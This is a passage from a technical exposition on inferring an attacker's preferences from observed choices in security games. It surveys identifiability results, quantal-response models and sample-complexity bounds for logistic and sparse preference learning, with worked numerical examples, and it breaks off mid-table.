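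### Preference or irrationality?

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if an agent behaves optimally, a learner who can choose which environments to watch it in needs only a few to remove every ambiguity about its rewards except the constant and the scale. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make no assumption about rationality and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion.

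They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two, namely the rule "ignore the reward and behave like this". Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out a single reward function. In the three-site example, an attacker who goes to A when the patrol divides its time evenly could fit any of these descriptions:

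| How the attacker chooses | Utilities | Target under an even split | Target if the patrol is always at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | The true ones | A | B |
| Takes the worst option | The true ones with every sign reversed | A | B |
| Goes to A from habit | Zero everywhere | A | A |
| Takes the best option | 1 at A and 0 elsewhere, whatever the coverage | A | A |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest hypothesis, as scientists often do when several fit, doesn't help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and "ignore the reward and behave like this" contains little else, so it is among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to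 the program, so a reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. The true pair is probably more complex than degenerate pairs like "ignore the reward", because it has to specify people's biases in detail, for example why irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last claim is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The results about simplicity depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

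Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines meant to give people what they want, for which a reversed reward function would be disastrous. A defender has an easier task, because an attacker who takes the worst option on a reversed scale goes wherever an ordinary attacker would go under every defence. The defender therefore loses nothing by treating it as ordinary. It does matter whether an attacker is following a habit or a preference that responds to coverage, but the park can test for this by moving the patrol. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still has some force, because the park can never try every defence, and some planner will always fit the past choices and do something unexpected under the next defence. They call the assumptions that would exclude such planners normative, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

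Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two modest sets of assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Both sets assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The first adds that the person is close to optimal, and the second that the observer already knows the rewards in some tasks. The researchers simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around small grids, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, and trained a neural network to imitate how each agent planned. They then measured how much of the available reward a planner could collect using the inferred reward function.

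| Method | Share of the maximum reward, average over 12 kinds of agent |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assume quantal response | 80% |
| Learn the planner, starting close to optimal | 86% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and reward together, with no such help | 3% |

The method in the last row demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point in practice. It learned almost nothing about what an optimal agent wanted, yet it correctly predicted 72% of that agent's moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started close to optimal.

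The learned neural-network planners also did worse when the agent was optimal, recovering about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact planner that assumed near-perfect rationality. The exact planner also beat them on every agent that was biased but not noisy, but it collected only 9% with two of the six noisy agents. This suggests that when inferring an attacker's preferences, allowing for noise is more urgent than finding the exact bias, although these were simulated agents in very simple worlds.

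### When are the weights unique?

Quantal response with a known β is an assumption strong enough to give an exact test. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, derive it for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let the attacker's utility be w · f(i, j) when the attacker takes action i and the defender takes action j, where f lists the d features of that outcome. The two players are in a logit equilibrium, each responding to the other by the quantal formula. The log-odds equation for the attacker's action i against its action 1 then becomes

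w · (average of f(i, j) − f(1, j) over the defender's play) = ln(P_i / P_1) / β

The defender wants the attacker's utility to be low, so the defender's choices satisfy similar equations with a minus sign on the right. If the attacker has a actions and the defender has b, there are (a − 1) + (b − 1) equations. The averaged feature differences form the rows of a matrix with d columns. The weights are unique exactly when this matrix has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent. This requires d ≤ a + b − 2.

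An example that passes has only two sites, A and B, with one patrol and β = 1. The two features are loot and capture. Loot is 2 at A and 1 at B if the patrol is elsewhere, and 0 otherwise. Capture is 1 if the patrol is at the attacked site, and 0 otherwise. The attacker and the patrol have two actions each, so a + b − 2 = 2, which is just enough for two weights. Suppose the patrol is at A on 60% of days and the attacks are split evenly between the sites.

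- Attacking A instead of B changes average loot by 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.2 and average capture by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The two attacks are equally common, so 0.2w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 0.
- Patrolling A instead of B changes average loot by −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.5 and average capture by 0. The odds of patrolling A are 1.5, so −0.5w₁ = −ln 1.5 = −0.41.

The rows (0.2, 0.2) and (−0.5, 0) are independent, and the only solution is w₁ = 0.81 and w₂ = −0.81.

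Now suppose both sites hold loot of 1. There are as many equations as before, but the test fails. Because the sites are identical, both players divide their time evenly whatever the weights are, so every averaged difference is zero and the matrix has rank 0. An attacker with a weight of −1 on capture would leave the same records as one with a weight of −100. If the defender departs from equilibrium and spends 70% of its time at A, the attacker's row becomes (−0.4, 0.4). Its choices then reveal w₁ − w₂ but neither weight alone, because loot and capture always add up to 1 here, and raising both weights by the same amount adds a constant to every utility.

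A defender applying the test to its own records can rely on its own equations only if it was already responding to the attacker's true utilities, which it is still trying to learn. Without its own row in the passing case, it would know only that w₂ = −w₁ and would have to change its defence to get the missing equation. If it patrolled A on half the days, the attacker's row would be (0.5, 0), which gives w₁ directly. More generally, each new defence can add up to a − 1 useful rows. Wu and colleagues consider a game without features, in which the attacker's utility can be different for every combination of actions. They find that a defender with m actions needs m linearly independent defences, however many actions the attacker has.

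### Estimating every compatible payoff

If the rank condition fails, a defender can keep all the weights that fit. Liao and colleagues define the feasible set as every list of weights that satisfies the equations, with a cap on the weights' overall size to keep the set bounded. In the example where the condition fails, with the patrol at A 70% of the time, suppose the log-odds of an attack on A are −0.8. Then w₁ − w₂ = 2, and the feasible set is a line segment containing (1, −1), (2, 0) and (0, −2). Because observed frequencies have sampling error, their method accepts any weights that satisfy the estimated equations within a tolerance. With high probability, the resulting set contains the feasible set, so observing more attacks does not narrow it to a single point. The distance between the two sets shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of attacks observed.

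*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) uses neither quantal response nor features. Two players, each with n actions, play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. An observer sees only their actions and tries to find every pair of payoff tables, with entries between −1 and 1, for which this behaviour would be an equilibrium. The observer succeeds if every pair in the true set is within ε of the estimated set and every pair in the estimated set is within ε of the true set.

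If the equilibrium is exact, inferring an attacker's payoffs from its choices can be impossible. An attacker who chooses between targets A and B and never strikes A must like B at least as much as A. But one who strikes A once in a million attacks must like the two equally, because in an exact equilibrium nobody ever uses an inferior option. The two attackers therefore have very different sets of compatible payoffs, but no realistic record of attacks is long enough to distinguish them.

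Barbara and colleagues offer two ways out. One is to assume that each player takes every action either never or with probability at least p. The number of observations needed, up to constant and logarithmic factors, is then

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)) + (n + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

The first part is the number of observations it takes to be confident of having seen every action in use. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 300. The second part is the cost of estimating the frequencies accurately. The other way out is to let the players fall short of their best response by up to α. An attacker who strikes A 5% of the time and one who never does then have almost the same compatible payoffs. With α = 0.2, A can be better than B by at most 0.21 for the one and 0.20 for the other. The number of observations needed becomes

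(n + ln(1/δ)) / (αε²)

so a tenfold reduction in α requires ten times as much data. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than constant or logarithmic factors, provided in the second case that ε is small enough. The method that achieves them is simple. It counts how often each player takes each action and returns all the payoff tables for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium.

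The estimated set always includes an attacker who doesn't care what happens, because, as Barbara and colleagues note, a payoff table of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium. A defender planning against the whole set would have to allow for that attacker or add an assumption that excludes them. Quantal response is one such assumption, because under it an indifferent attacker would choose all sites equally often.

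### How much variation is enough?

Varying the defence has removed several of these ambiguities, but a defender still needs to know what kind of variation to use and how much. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study firms that repeatedly decide whether to enter a market while watching a rival. The firm is like the attacker and the rival like the defender. The firm's payoffs are hard to infer from its choices for two reasons. The choices reflect future prospects as well as current profit, so rewards can shift between present and future without changing behaviour. They also reflect an average over what the rival might do.

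To separate the payoffs that go with different rival actions, the observer must see the firm face different rival strategies. To separate present payoffs from future ones, the observer generally also needs a change in how actions affect later conditions. In computer security, the counterparts would be changes in how often staff inspect each machine and in how quickly they can restore a compromised one. In the smallest example, with two states of the world and two actions for each side, the observer needs three rival strategies and two sets of rules for how conditions change to determine the firm's eight payoffs up to a constant, which is the most that behaviour can reveal. Extra variation of one kind cannot make up for a lack of the other, unless the observer already knows something about how the payoffs depend on the rival. The payoffs must also stay the same throughout.

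In general, with M states and K numbers describing how a payoff depends on the rival's action, the observer needs at least (MK − 1)/(M − 1) different rival strategies, rounded up. Suppose a defender has five guard posts, each either staffed or empty, and there are at least 32 states. If the attacker's payoff can depend on every combination of posts, K is 32 and the defender must try 33 strategies. If each post has a separate effect, K is 6 and seven strategies are enough.

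These counts don't capture how different the strategies must be. Rival entry rates of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy the rank condition but be too similar to be useful in practice. Liu and Lin prove that when an effect depends on one rival, reducing the variation in that rival's strategy to a tenth of its size requires about a hundred times as much data. When an effect depends on two rivals jointly, the same reduction for both requires ten thousand times as much, because the effect shows up only when both change their behaviour. Joint effects need this extra data because the rivals act independently. A single defender can coordinate its guards, and in Liu and Lin's main construction, coordinated variation removes the extra requirement.

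They use American Airlines' decisions about which routes to enter as an example, with Southwest as the rival. The data cover 241 routes and 2,204 combinations of route and quarter in which both carriers appear. Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so few cases show what American does when Southwest is absent. In the main specification, the rank was 42 out of 48. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest on American's payoffs had an uncertainty interval 52.7 log-odds units wide, while American's observed behaviour varied over a range of only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information. Similarly, a park that has guarded its waterhole almost every day for years has little data on what attackers do when the waterhole is unguarded.

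## How many choices does it take to learn linear preferences?

If a defender's records vary enough to identify the attacker's feature weights, how many records it needs depends mainly on what it wants to know and how often the attacker errs. The results below are for passive data, and most concern choices between two options. They carry over fairly well to larger sets of targets because, under quantal response, the relative odds of an attack on two sites don't depend on the other sites.

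### Predicting choices without errors

Let Δ be the second site's feature list minus the first's. An attacker who never errs picks the second site if w · Δ is positive and the first if it is negative. Each comparison is a point Δ in a space with d dimensions, and the weights define a flat boundary through the origin that separates choices of the second site from choices of the first. Each side of the boundary is a halfspace, so predicting the attacker's choices means learning a halfspace from examples, one of the oldest problems in machine learning.

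Ge and colleagues use this equivalence to show that error-free choices are efficiently learnable for prediction. Up to a constant factor, the number of observations needed is

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues proved in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) that the support vector machine achieves this rate, settling a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised in 1974. The support vector machine chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. A method that picks any weights consistent with the records may need more data, by a factor of up to ln(1/ε), which is about 3 when ε is 0.05. For an error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 150 choices with the three features of SUQR and about 490 with 20 features. Because the constant in the formula is unknown, the ratio between these numbers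 is more informative than the numbers themselves.

No method can do better than this rate, and a simple example shows why it must depend on the number of features. Suppose nearly all the records show the same comparison, which depends on one feature. The remaining share, 4ε, is split equally among d − 1 rare comparisons, each between sites that differ in just one of the other features. A defender who has never seen the comparison for a feature can only guess whether the attacker likes that feature. After (d − 1)/(8ε) records, each rare comparison has appeared 0.5 times on average, and about 61% of them have not appeared at all. The defender guesses half of those wrong, for an error of 4ε × 0.61 × ½, or about 1.2ε. With 21 features, 50 records are too few to bring the error down to ε = 0.05.

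An attacker usually has more than two options, but more options need not require more observations. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014), Balcan, Daniely and colleagues consider any chooser who picks the option with the highest weighted sum of d features. They show that, if there are no exact ties, a version of the support vector machine needs at most about (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε observations, however many options there are. This result covers a best-responding attacker with a long list of targets.

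Their own application is a shopper who faces changing prices and budgets. There are d goods, one unit of each, and the shopper's utility is a weighted sum of the amounts bought. The shopper buys goods in order of value per unit of money, highest first, until the budget runs out. If three goods are worth 6, 3 and 2 and cost 3, 1 and 2, a shopper with 2.5 to spend buys all of the second good, half of the first and none of the third. A poacher with one night to divide among several sites has a similar problem, where the hours available replace the budget and the time each site takes replaces the price.

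For this shopper, Balcan and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (d − 1 + ln(1/δ))/ε, so the sample complexity is d/ε apart from a logarithmic factor. The best earlier upper bound was d²/ε, which is 20 times as large with 20 goods. The result depends heavily on linearity. They cite a result by Beigman and Vohra that if utility is known only to be increasing and concave, no finite number of purchases guarantees good predictions.

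### Near-ties

Real attackers make mistakes, most often when two options are close in value. A prediction still counts as correct only if it identifies the option with the higher true utility, even if the attacker picked the other one. A defender who sees the same comparison repeatedly can find the better option by counting which one the attacker chooses more often, but the number of repeats needed rises steeply as the two utilities get closer. The table gives the number of repeats needed for the better option's expected share of choices to exceed one half by two standard errors, assuming quantal response with β = 1.

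| Gap in utility | Chance of choosing the better site | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 71% | about 20 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 160,000 |

Ge and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result by imagining a source of data that always presents the same nearly tied pair. If the noise is continuous at zero, as it is in the logit, they can choose a pair so close that the number of observations needed grows exponentially in 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, exp(1/ε) is nearly 500 million. Their argument supports the stronger conclusion that no finite number of observations is enough for every possible source of data, because the gap can be arbitrarily small.

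This standard is stricter than a defender needs for planning patrols. A defender who gets a gap of 0.01 the wrong way round expects 49.75% of attacks at a site that will receive 50.25%, which hardly matters. But near-ties aren't rare in security, because good defences create them. The best defence in the three-site example leaves A and B exactly tied at 0.2, so a defender who comes close to it will collect records in which the attacker's choices between A and B look like coin tosses.

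Prediction becomes feasible again if near-ties are rare enough. The usual requirement, the Tsybakov noise condition, is that the share of comparisons in which the attacker's chance of error is within t of one half shrinks at least as fast as some power of t. For example, if utility gaps are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and β = 1, the chance of error is roughly ½ minus a quarter of the gap's size, so the share is about 4t and the condition holds. Ge and colleagues prove that linear preferences are efficiently learnable for prediction if the noise is logistic or Gaussian and the features of the paired options are well spread, meaning that they have no heavy tails, do not pile up in any narrow band, and do not leave any direction near the centre empty. The number of observations is polynomial in d/ε, but the theorem doesn't specify the exponent, so a defender can't use it to plan how much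 data to collect.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) has a bound that is easier to interpret. An estimate can name the wrong option only if its error about the gap is at least as large as the gap itself. For any threshold k, the share of correct predictions is therefore at least

(share of comparisons with a gap of at least k) − c × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

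Here c is a constant, and complexity grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks with more data. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the options. It is near zero for the two villages whose poachers never face a common choice. We can choose the threshold k to give the best guarantee. A higher k excludes more near-ties from the first term but makes the second term smaller. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses the same two quantities for training data in which one of the compared answers is the best of N candidates, so the way the pairs arise affects how much data the learner needs.

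### Why noise can help to recover the weights

A defender planning new patrols needs to know the weights themselves, and even error-free choices may not reveal them. Ge and colleagues assume that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and consider data in which one option beats the other on every feature. In a park, this could happen if the sites with more animals were also always easier to reach. Attackers would then make the same choices whether they cared about animals, access or both, so the defender could predict choices of this kind perfectly without learning the weights. An attacker who cares only about animals has weights of (1, 0), and one who cares only about access has weights of (0, 1). These are √2 apart, so any estimate must be at least √2/2 from one of them, however many choices the defender sees.

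Now let the same attacker choose by quantal response with β = 1, and drop the convention that the weights add up to 1. Suppose one pair of sites differs by 0.6 in animals and 0.2 in access, and another by 0.2 and 0.6. If the better site gets 80.2% of attacks in the first pair and 73.1% in the second, the log-odds are 1.4 and 1.0:

0.6w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 1.4

0.2w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 1.0

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The attacker's occasional mistakes have made the weights recoverable.

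This information comes from knowing how the noise is distributed. Without the logit formula, 80.2% would show only that the attacker usually prefers the first site. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that under the logit and similar models, estimates of the options' values converge on the truth as long as a chain of comparisons links every option to every other. If the observer assumes only that the better option wins more often than not, the estimates may not converge even with such a chain. Suppose the better option wins 70% of the time, however large the gap in value. Then A and B may both beat C 70% of the time, and the observer can't tell which of them is better without a direct comparison. Under the logit, the same record would mean that A and B are equally good.

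A defender who uses the logit to recover weights therefore depends more on the formula being correct than one who only wants to predict choices. Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood recovers weights at the same rate with any other noise distribution whose log-likelihood is curved enough over the range of utility gaps that occur, but the defender has to know which distribution the noise follows.

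### The accuracy of a logistic estimate

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives the standard bound for logistic choices between pairs. The paper is about training language models on people's ratings, but the mathematics is the same for an attacker choosing between two sites.

Let ŵ be the maximum-likelihood estimate and e = ŵ − w its error. The covariance matrix of the feature differences is S = (1/N) Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ. Zhu and colleagues measure the error in the covariance norm:

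‖e‖²_S = eᵀSe = (1/N) Σ (e · Δᵢ)²

This is the average squared error in the estimated utility gaps across the recorded comparisons. It can be bounded in three steps.

1. Maximum likelihood minimises the average loss, −(1/N) Σ ln P(choice i). At the true weights, the slope of this loss is g = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)Δᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the attacker picked the second site and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the true chance of that choice. The slope would be zero if the frequencies matched the probabilities exactly. Its expected squared size, in the norm that uses the inverse of S, is at most d/(4N), because (pᵢ − yᵢ)² averages at most ¼ and ΔᵢᵀS⁻¹Δᵢ averages exactly d over the record.

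2. The loss curves upwards. If no utility gap is larger than M, either under the true weights or under any weights that the defender considers, then p(1 − p) is never below γ = 1/(2 + exp(M) + exp(−M)). The loss at ŵ is therefore at least the loss at w plus g · e + (γ/2)‖e‖²_S.

3. The loss at ŵ is no higher than at w, so (γ/2)‖e‖²_S is at most −g · e, which is at most the size of g times ‖e‖_S. Dividing by ‖e‖_S leaves an error of at most 2/γ times the size of g, or roughly (1/γ)√(d/N).

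Allowing for an unlucky sample adds a term for confidence, and the full bound is

‖ŵ − w‖_S ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²N))

for some constant C. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as much.

The bound's dependence on d and N is the best possible. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for the case where every option has its own value, and Zhu and colleagues note that a similar argument works for general features. The bound also depends on γ, which falls from 0.20 to 0.0066 as the largest gap rises from 1 to 5, increasing the amount of data required nearly 900-fold. An increase that large would make a fairly rational attacker hard to study, but the bound covers the worst case and is far too pessimistic for many kinds of data.

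### From prediction to recovery

A small error in the covariance norm means that the estimate gets the utility gaps right for comparisons like those in the record. To bound the recovery error, the defender needs the smallest eigenvalue of S, λ. This is the average squared feature difference along the direction in which the records vary least. The squared recovery error is at most ‖e‖²_S/λ, so a recovery error of ε requires about

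N = C²(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²λε²)

If λ is 100 times smaller, the defender needs 100 times the data.

Correlated features can easily make λ that small. Suppose the two features are animal density and coverage, rescaled so that the squared difference in each averages 1. If the differences have a correlation of r, the eigenvalues of S are 1 + r and 1 − r. When choices are close to even, the standard error of the estimate along a direction with eigenvalue λ is about √(4/(Nλ)).

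| Correlation of density and coverage | Smallest eigenvalue | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 40,000 |

In the last row, the defender quickly learns the sum of the two weights, because density and coverage nearly always rise together, but learns their difference slowly. Suppose the true weights are 1 on density and −1 on coverage. After 400 choices, the estimated difference is 2 with a standard error of 1.4, so the defender can't rule out that poachers ignore both features. (If the correlation were exactly 1, no number of choices could rule this out.) The defender's forecasts would still be good as long as patrols kept following the animals.

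The eigenvalue also falls 100-fold if all the differences shrink to a tenth of their size, as they would if the park varied coverage only between 0.30 and 0.33 instead of between 0.2 and 0.5. Liu and Lin found the same factor for firms whose rivals rarely change course. λ depends on the units of the features, so it is informative only once the defender has put them on comparable scales.

### Are rational attackers easier to learn?

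Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, work out how the number of choices needed depends on the attacker's rationality when the feature differences are independent and normally distributed. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1 and estimate its direction, which gives the relative importance of the features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the formula for the number of choices changes form twice as β rises. The last column is for 10 features and an error of 0.1, an angle of about 6 degrees.

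| Rationality | Order of the sample complexity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β below about 1 | d/(β²ε²) | 100,000 at β = 0.1 |
| β between about 1 and 1/ε | d/(βε²) | 200 at β = 5 |
| β above about 1/ε | d/ε | 100 |

Learning the preferences of an attacker who chooses nearly at random takes a very large number of choices. A more rational attacker requires fewer, until errors become so rare that the problem is the same as learning a halfspace without noise. Error-free choices are enough to recover the preference direction here because normally distributed differences point in every direction, so one feature's effect can't mask another's. Hsu and Mazumdar prove lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors, but the constants are far apart. For β = 1, the table's formula gives 1,000 choices, while their explicit lower bound is about 15.

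The length of the weight vector follows the opposite pattern. Since β and the utilities enter only as a product, let the length of w now stand for β. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, show that for normally distributed features and β of at least about 3, maximum likelihood has errors of order

direction: √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (βN))

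length: √(β³(d + ln(1/δ)) / N)

If β doubles, the defender needs half as much data for the same accuracy about direction and eight times as much for the same accuracy about length. A defender can learn quite early that an attacker cares twice as much about loot as about distance, but still be unsure how reliably the attacker acts on that preference.

With too few observations, the maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't exist. If some set of weights correctly predicts every choice, scaling up those weights always makes the observed choices more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and software will return huge weights or an error message. Chardon and colleagues prove that avoiding this takes a number of observations of order β(d + ln(1/δ)), and that when there are many features and N is far below βd, the estimate almost certainly doesn't exist. When it doesn't exist, a defender can limit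 or penalize the size of the weights, or use a support vector machine, which in its basic form works only when some set of weights predicts every choice.

These results are much milder than the exponential penalty in Zhu and colleagues' bound, because normally distributed features keep producing close comparisons, which carry most of the information about direction. Two-valued features may not produce them. Suppose an intruder cares only about whether a machine has a known flaw, and sees only pairs in which one machine has it and the other doesn't. Every utility gap is then the same size. If it is 10, the intruder picks the flawless machine about once in 22,000 choices, and the defender can hardly estimate the weight until that happens. If many two-valued features matter about equally, their effects often nearly cancel, and the milder results apply again up to a β of order √d.

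### Using structure to need less data

A company may log hundreds of properties of every machine, of which an intruder considers only a handful. If at most k of the d weights are not zero, the preferences are sparse. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that the best achievable squared error in the covariance norm then falls from order d/N to order

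k ln(d/k) / N

If only 5 features matter, the numerator drops from 100 to about 15 when there are 100 features, and from 1,000 to about 26 when there are 1,000. The logarithmic factor comes from not knowing in advance which features matter. Their lower bound has the same form, so no method can avoid this factor.

Yao and colleagues prove the rate is achievable with a method that would have to fit a separate model to every possible set of k features, and there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features from 100. A practical alternative is to maximise the likelihood minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which pushes most small weights to exactly zero. This achieves k ln(d)/N, nearly the best rate, but only if no small group of features is nearly a combination of others. Without that condition, their guarantee weakens to √(k ln(d)/N), and halving the squared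 error takes four times the data rather than twice. If a park's patrols follow the animals, patrol levels can be closely predicted from animal numbers, so only the weaker guarantee applies.

Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated choices with 100 features, and it helped most when data were scarce and few features mattered. They also used it to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, with 2,048 features taken from a small language model. Accuracy rose by at least 3% when they trained only the weights on those features, and by 0.9% when they retrained the whole model. In one dataset the method kept 4.5% of the features after 800 comparisons and 7.5% after 3,200. This increase is expected because the penalty shrinks as data accumulate, so the experiment doesn't establish how many features people really use.

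A defender facing many attackers can also use all their choices together to learn what they have in common. *LoRe* (2025) does this for chatbot users. It assumes that each user's weights are a combination of a few shared directions, and learns those directions from all users together. For attackers, one direction might be greed and another caution, and each attacker would have their own mix. The table shows how many numbers the defender would have to estimate with 50 features and 200 attackers.

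| Assumption | Numbers to estimate | Extra numbers for a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Every attacker has separate weights | 10,000 | 50 |
| Weights combine three shared directions | 750 | 3 |
| All attackers have the same weights | 50 | 0 |

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on the same model and separates what users agree on from where they differ. This helps a defender most when a new attacker appears, because a few attacks may be enough to place them among the known types. But an attacker whose motives lie outside the shared directions will look like a mixture of familiar motives, and more data about that attacker won't correct the error while the directions stay fixed.

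Some kinds of sharing save fewer comparisons. *One for All* (2022) assumes that each person prefers options closer to their own ideal point, and that all M people measure distance in the same way. If options have d features, learning the distance measure takes about d² comparisons, which the group can split, but learning each person's ideal point takes about d more, so each person needs about d + d²/M. With 20 features, the formula gives 420 comparisons for one person, 40 each for a group of 20, and 24 each for a group of 100.

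Pooling also requires deciding how much weight each attacker's choices get. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which estimates shared directions for several parties at once, compares its method with one that weights every comparison equally and another that weights every party equally. If one intruder is responsible for half of a company's log, weighting every comparison equally gives an estimate that mostly describes that intruder. Weighting attackers equally, or estimating their separate mixes, again requires knowing which attacks came from the same source.

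### What does a missing feature cost?

All the bounds so far assume that the defender has listed every feature that matters. Suppose poachers have a weight of 1 on animal density and −1 on coverage, the two features have a correlation of 0.8, and the park has no data on animals. Coverage then stands in for density in the fit. When utility gaps are small, the estimated weight on coverage is roughly its true weight plus the density weight times the correlation, or −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. With 10,000 choices, the standard error is about 0.02, so the park would be confident that patrols barely deter poachers, even though the true weight is five times the estimate. If the density weight were 1.5, the estimate would be about +0.2, the same wrong sign as in the three-site regression on coverage alone.

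Leaving out a feature that is unrelated to the others instead adds variation that the defender can't explain, so the attacker looks less rational and all the estimated weights shrink towards zero. By a standard approximation, if the missing feature moves utility gaps by about 2 in either direction, the other weights come out about a third too small. The ratios between them stay the same, so the defender still knows how the attacker trades one feature off against another.

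More data will not fix either problem. Chardon and colleagues analyse maximum likelihood when the logit is wrong, including when a feature is missing. The estimate converges on the weights that best predict the recorded choices, which may not be the true ones. Getting close to these weights takes somewhat more data than when the logit is right, because the term (d + ln(1/δ)) in their bounds becomes (d + β ln(1/δ)), apart from logarithmic factors. With 20 features, β = 4 and a 1% chance of failure, the term rises from about 25 to 38. Balcan and colleagues give a similar guarantee for prediction: if the best linear rule mispredicts a share η of choices, a learner with enough data will mispredict at most η + ε. Neither guarantee covers a change of patrols, which is when predictions for the park with no animal counts would go wrong.

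Including every feature that might matter raises d, and correlated features also lower the smallest eigenvalue, which can increase the data needed far more than the rise in d does. A sparsity penalty can then introduce bias. If density and coverage nearly always move together, the penalised fit may keep coverage and set density to zero, leaving the defender with the same bias as if it had never counted the animals.

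## How many attacks must a defender observe?

The bounds so far mostly concern choices between two options, but a park has to learn from attacks on many sites, made while its patrols were changing. Two papers work out how many attacks that takes. Sinha and colleagues, who introduced generalised SUQR, bound the number needed to predict attacks under the kinds of defence already recorded. Haghtalab and colleagues bound the number needed to recover the attacker's utilities at every level of coverage. The two papers' advice on data also seems to conflict, since Sinha and colleagues want attacks against many different defences and Haghtalab and colleagues prefer many attacks against each of a few defences.

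### Counting the possible attackers

Sinha and colleagues measure predictions by log-loss, the quantity that maximum likelihood minimises. If the model assigned A a probability of 0.43 and the attacker chose A, the loss is −ln 0.43, or 0.84. The allowed error α is the most by which the fitted model's expected loss on new attacks may exceed that of the best model of the same form. An α of 0.5 is loose, because the fitted model's probabilities for the attacked targets can then be typically 39% lower than the best model's.

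The danger is that a bad model fits the record well by luck. For a single model this is easy to bound. If the loss on one attack can vary over a range of M, the chance that the average over N attacks is off by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2Nt²/M²). If the defender is choosing among K models, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for N gives

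N = (M² / 2t²) × (ln K + ln(2/δ))

The number of attacks therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

SUQR has infinitely many possible weights, so K has to be replaced by something finite. A covering number is the size of the shortest list of models such that every possible model is within a distance ε of one on the list. Models that are close together have almost the same loss on every attack, so a defender who can rule out bad luck for the list has nearly ruled it out for all of them. The bound that Sinha and colleagues derive has the same shape as the formula above:

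N = (576M² / α²) × (ln(1/δ) + ln(8C))

M is the width of the range that must contain each target's log-odds against a reference target. C is the largest covering number at a distance of α/(96n) over all sources of defences.

With n targets, generalised SUQR has n numbers to estimate: one weight on coverage and n − 1 constants. A grid of M/(2ε) values for each number is fine enough, which gives (M/2ε)ⁿ candidate models. With ε = α/(96n), the logarithm of that count is n ln(48Mn/α), so the bound on the number of attacks grows as n log n. Standard SUQR always has three weights, so its bound grows only as log n, and it grows at all because the grid must become finer as targets are added.

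Sinha and colleagues also study a much more flexible model, in which the log-odds can be any function of the defence that does not change too steeply. Coverage at one site may affect the appeal of every other site in any smooth way. We can count these functions approximately by dividing the space of defences into small cells and letting the function step up or down between neighbouring cells. Each extra cell then doubles the number of functions. A defence has n coordinates, each needing about n/α divisions, so there are about (n/α)ⁿ cells. The logarithm of the number of functions is therefore about (n/α)ⁿ for one target and n^(n+1)/αⁿ for n targets.

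The table evaluates these bounds at M = 10, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The first row assumes rewards and penalties of at most 1 in absolute value, and the last row omits all constants.

| Model | Growth with n | Attacks, 10 targets | Attacks, 100 targets |
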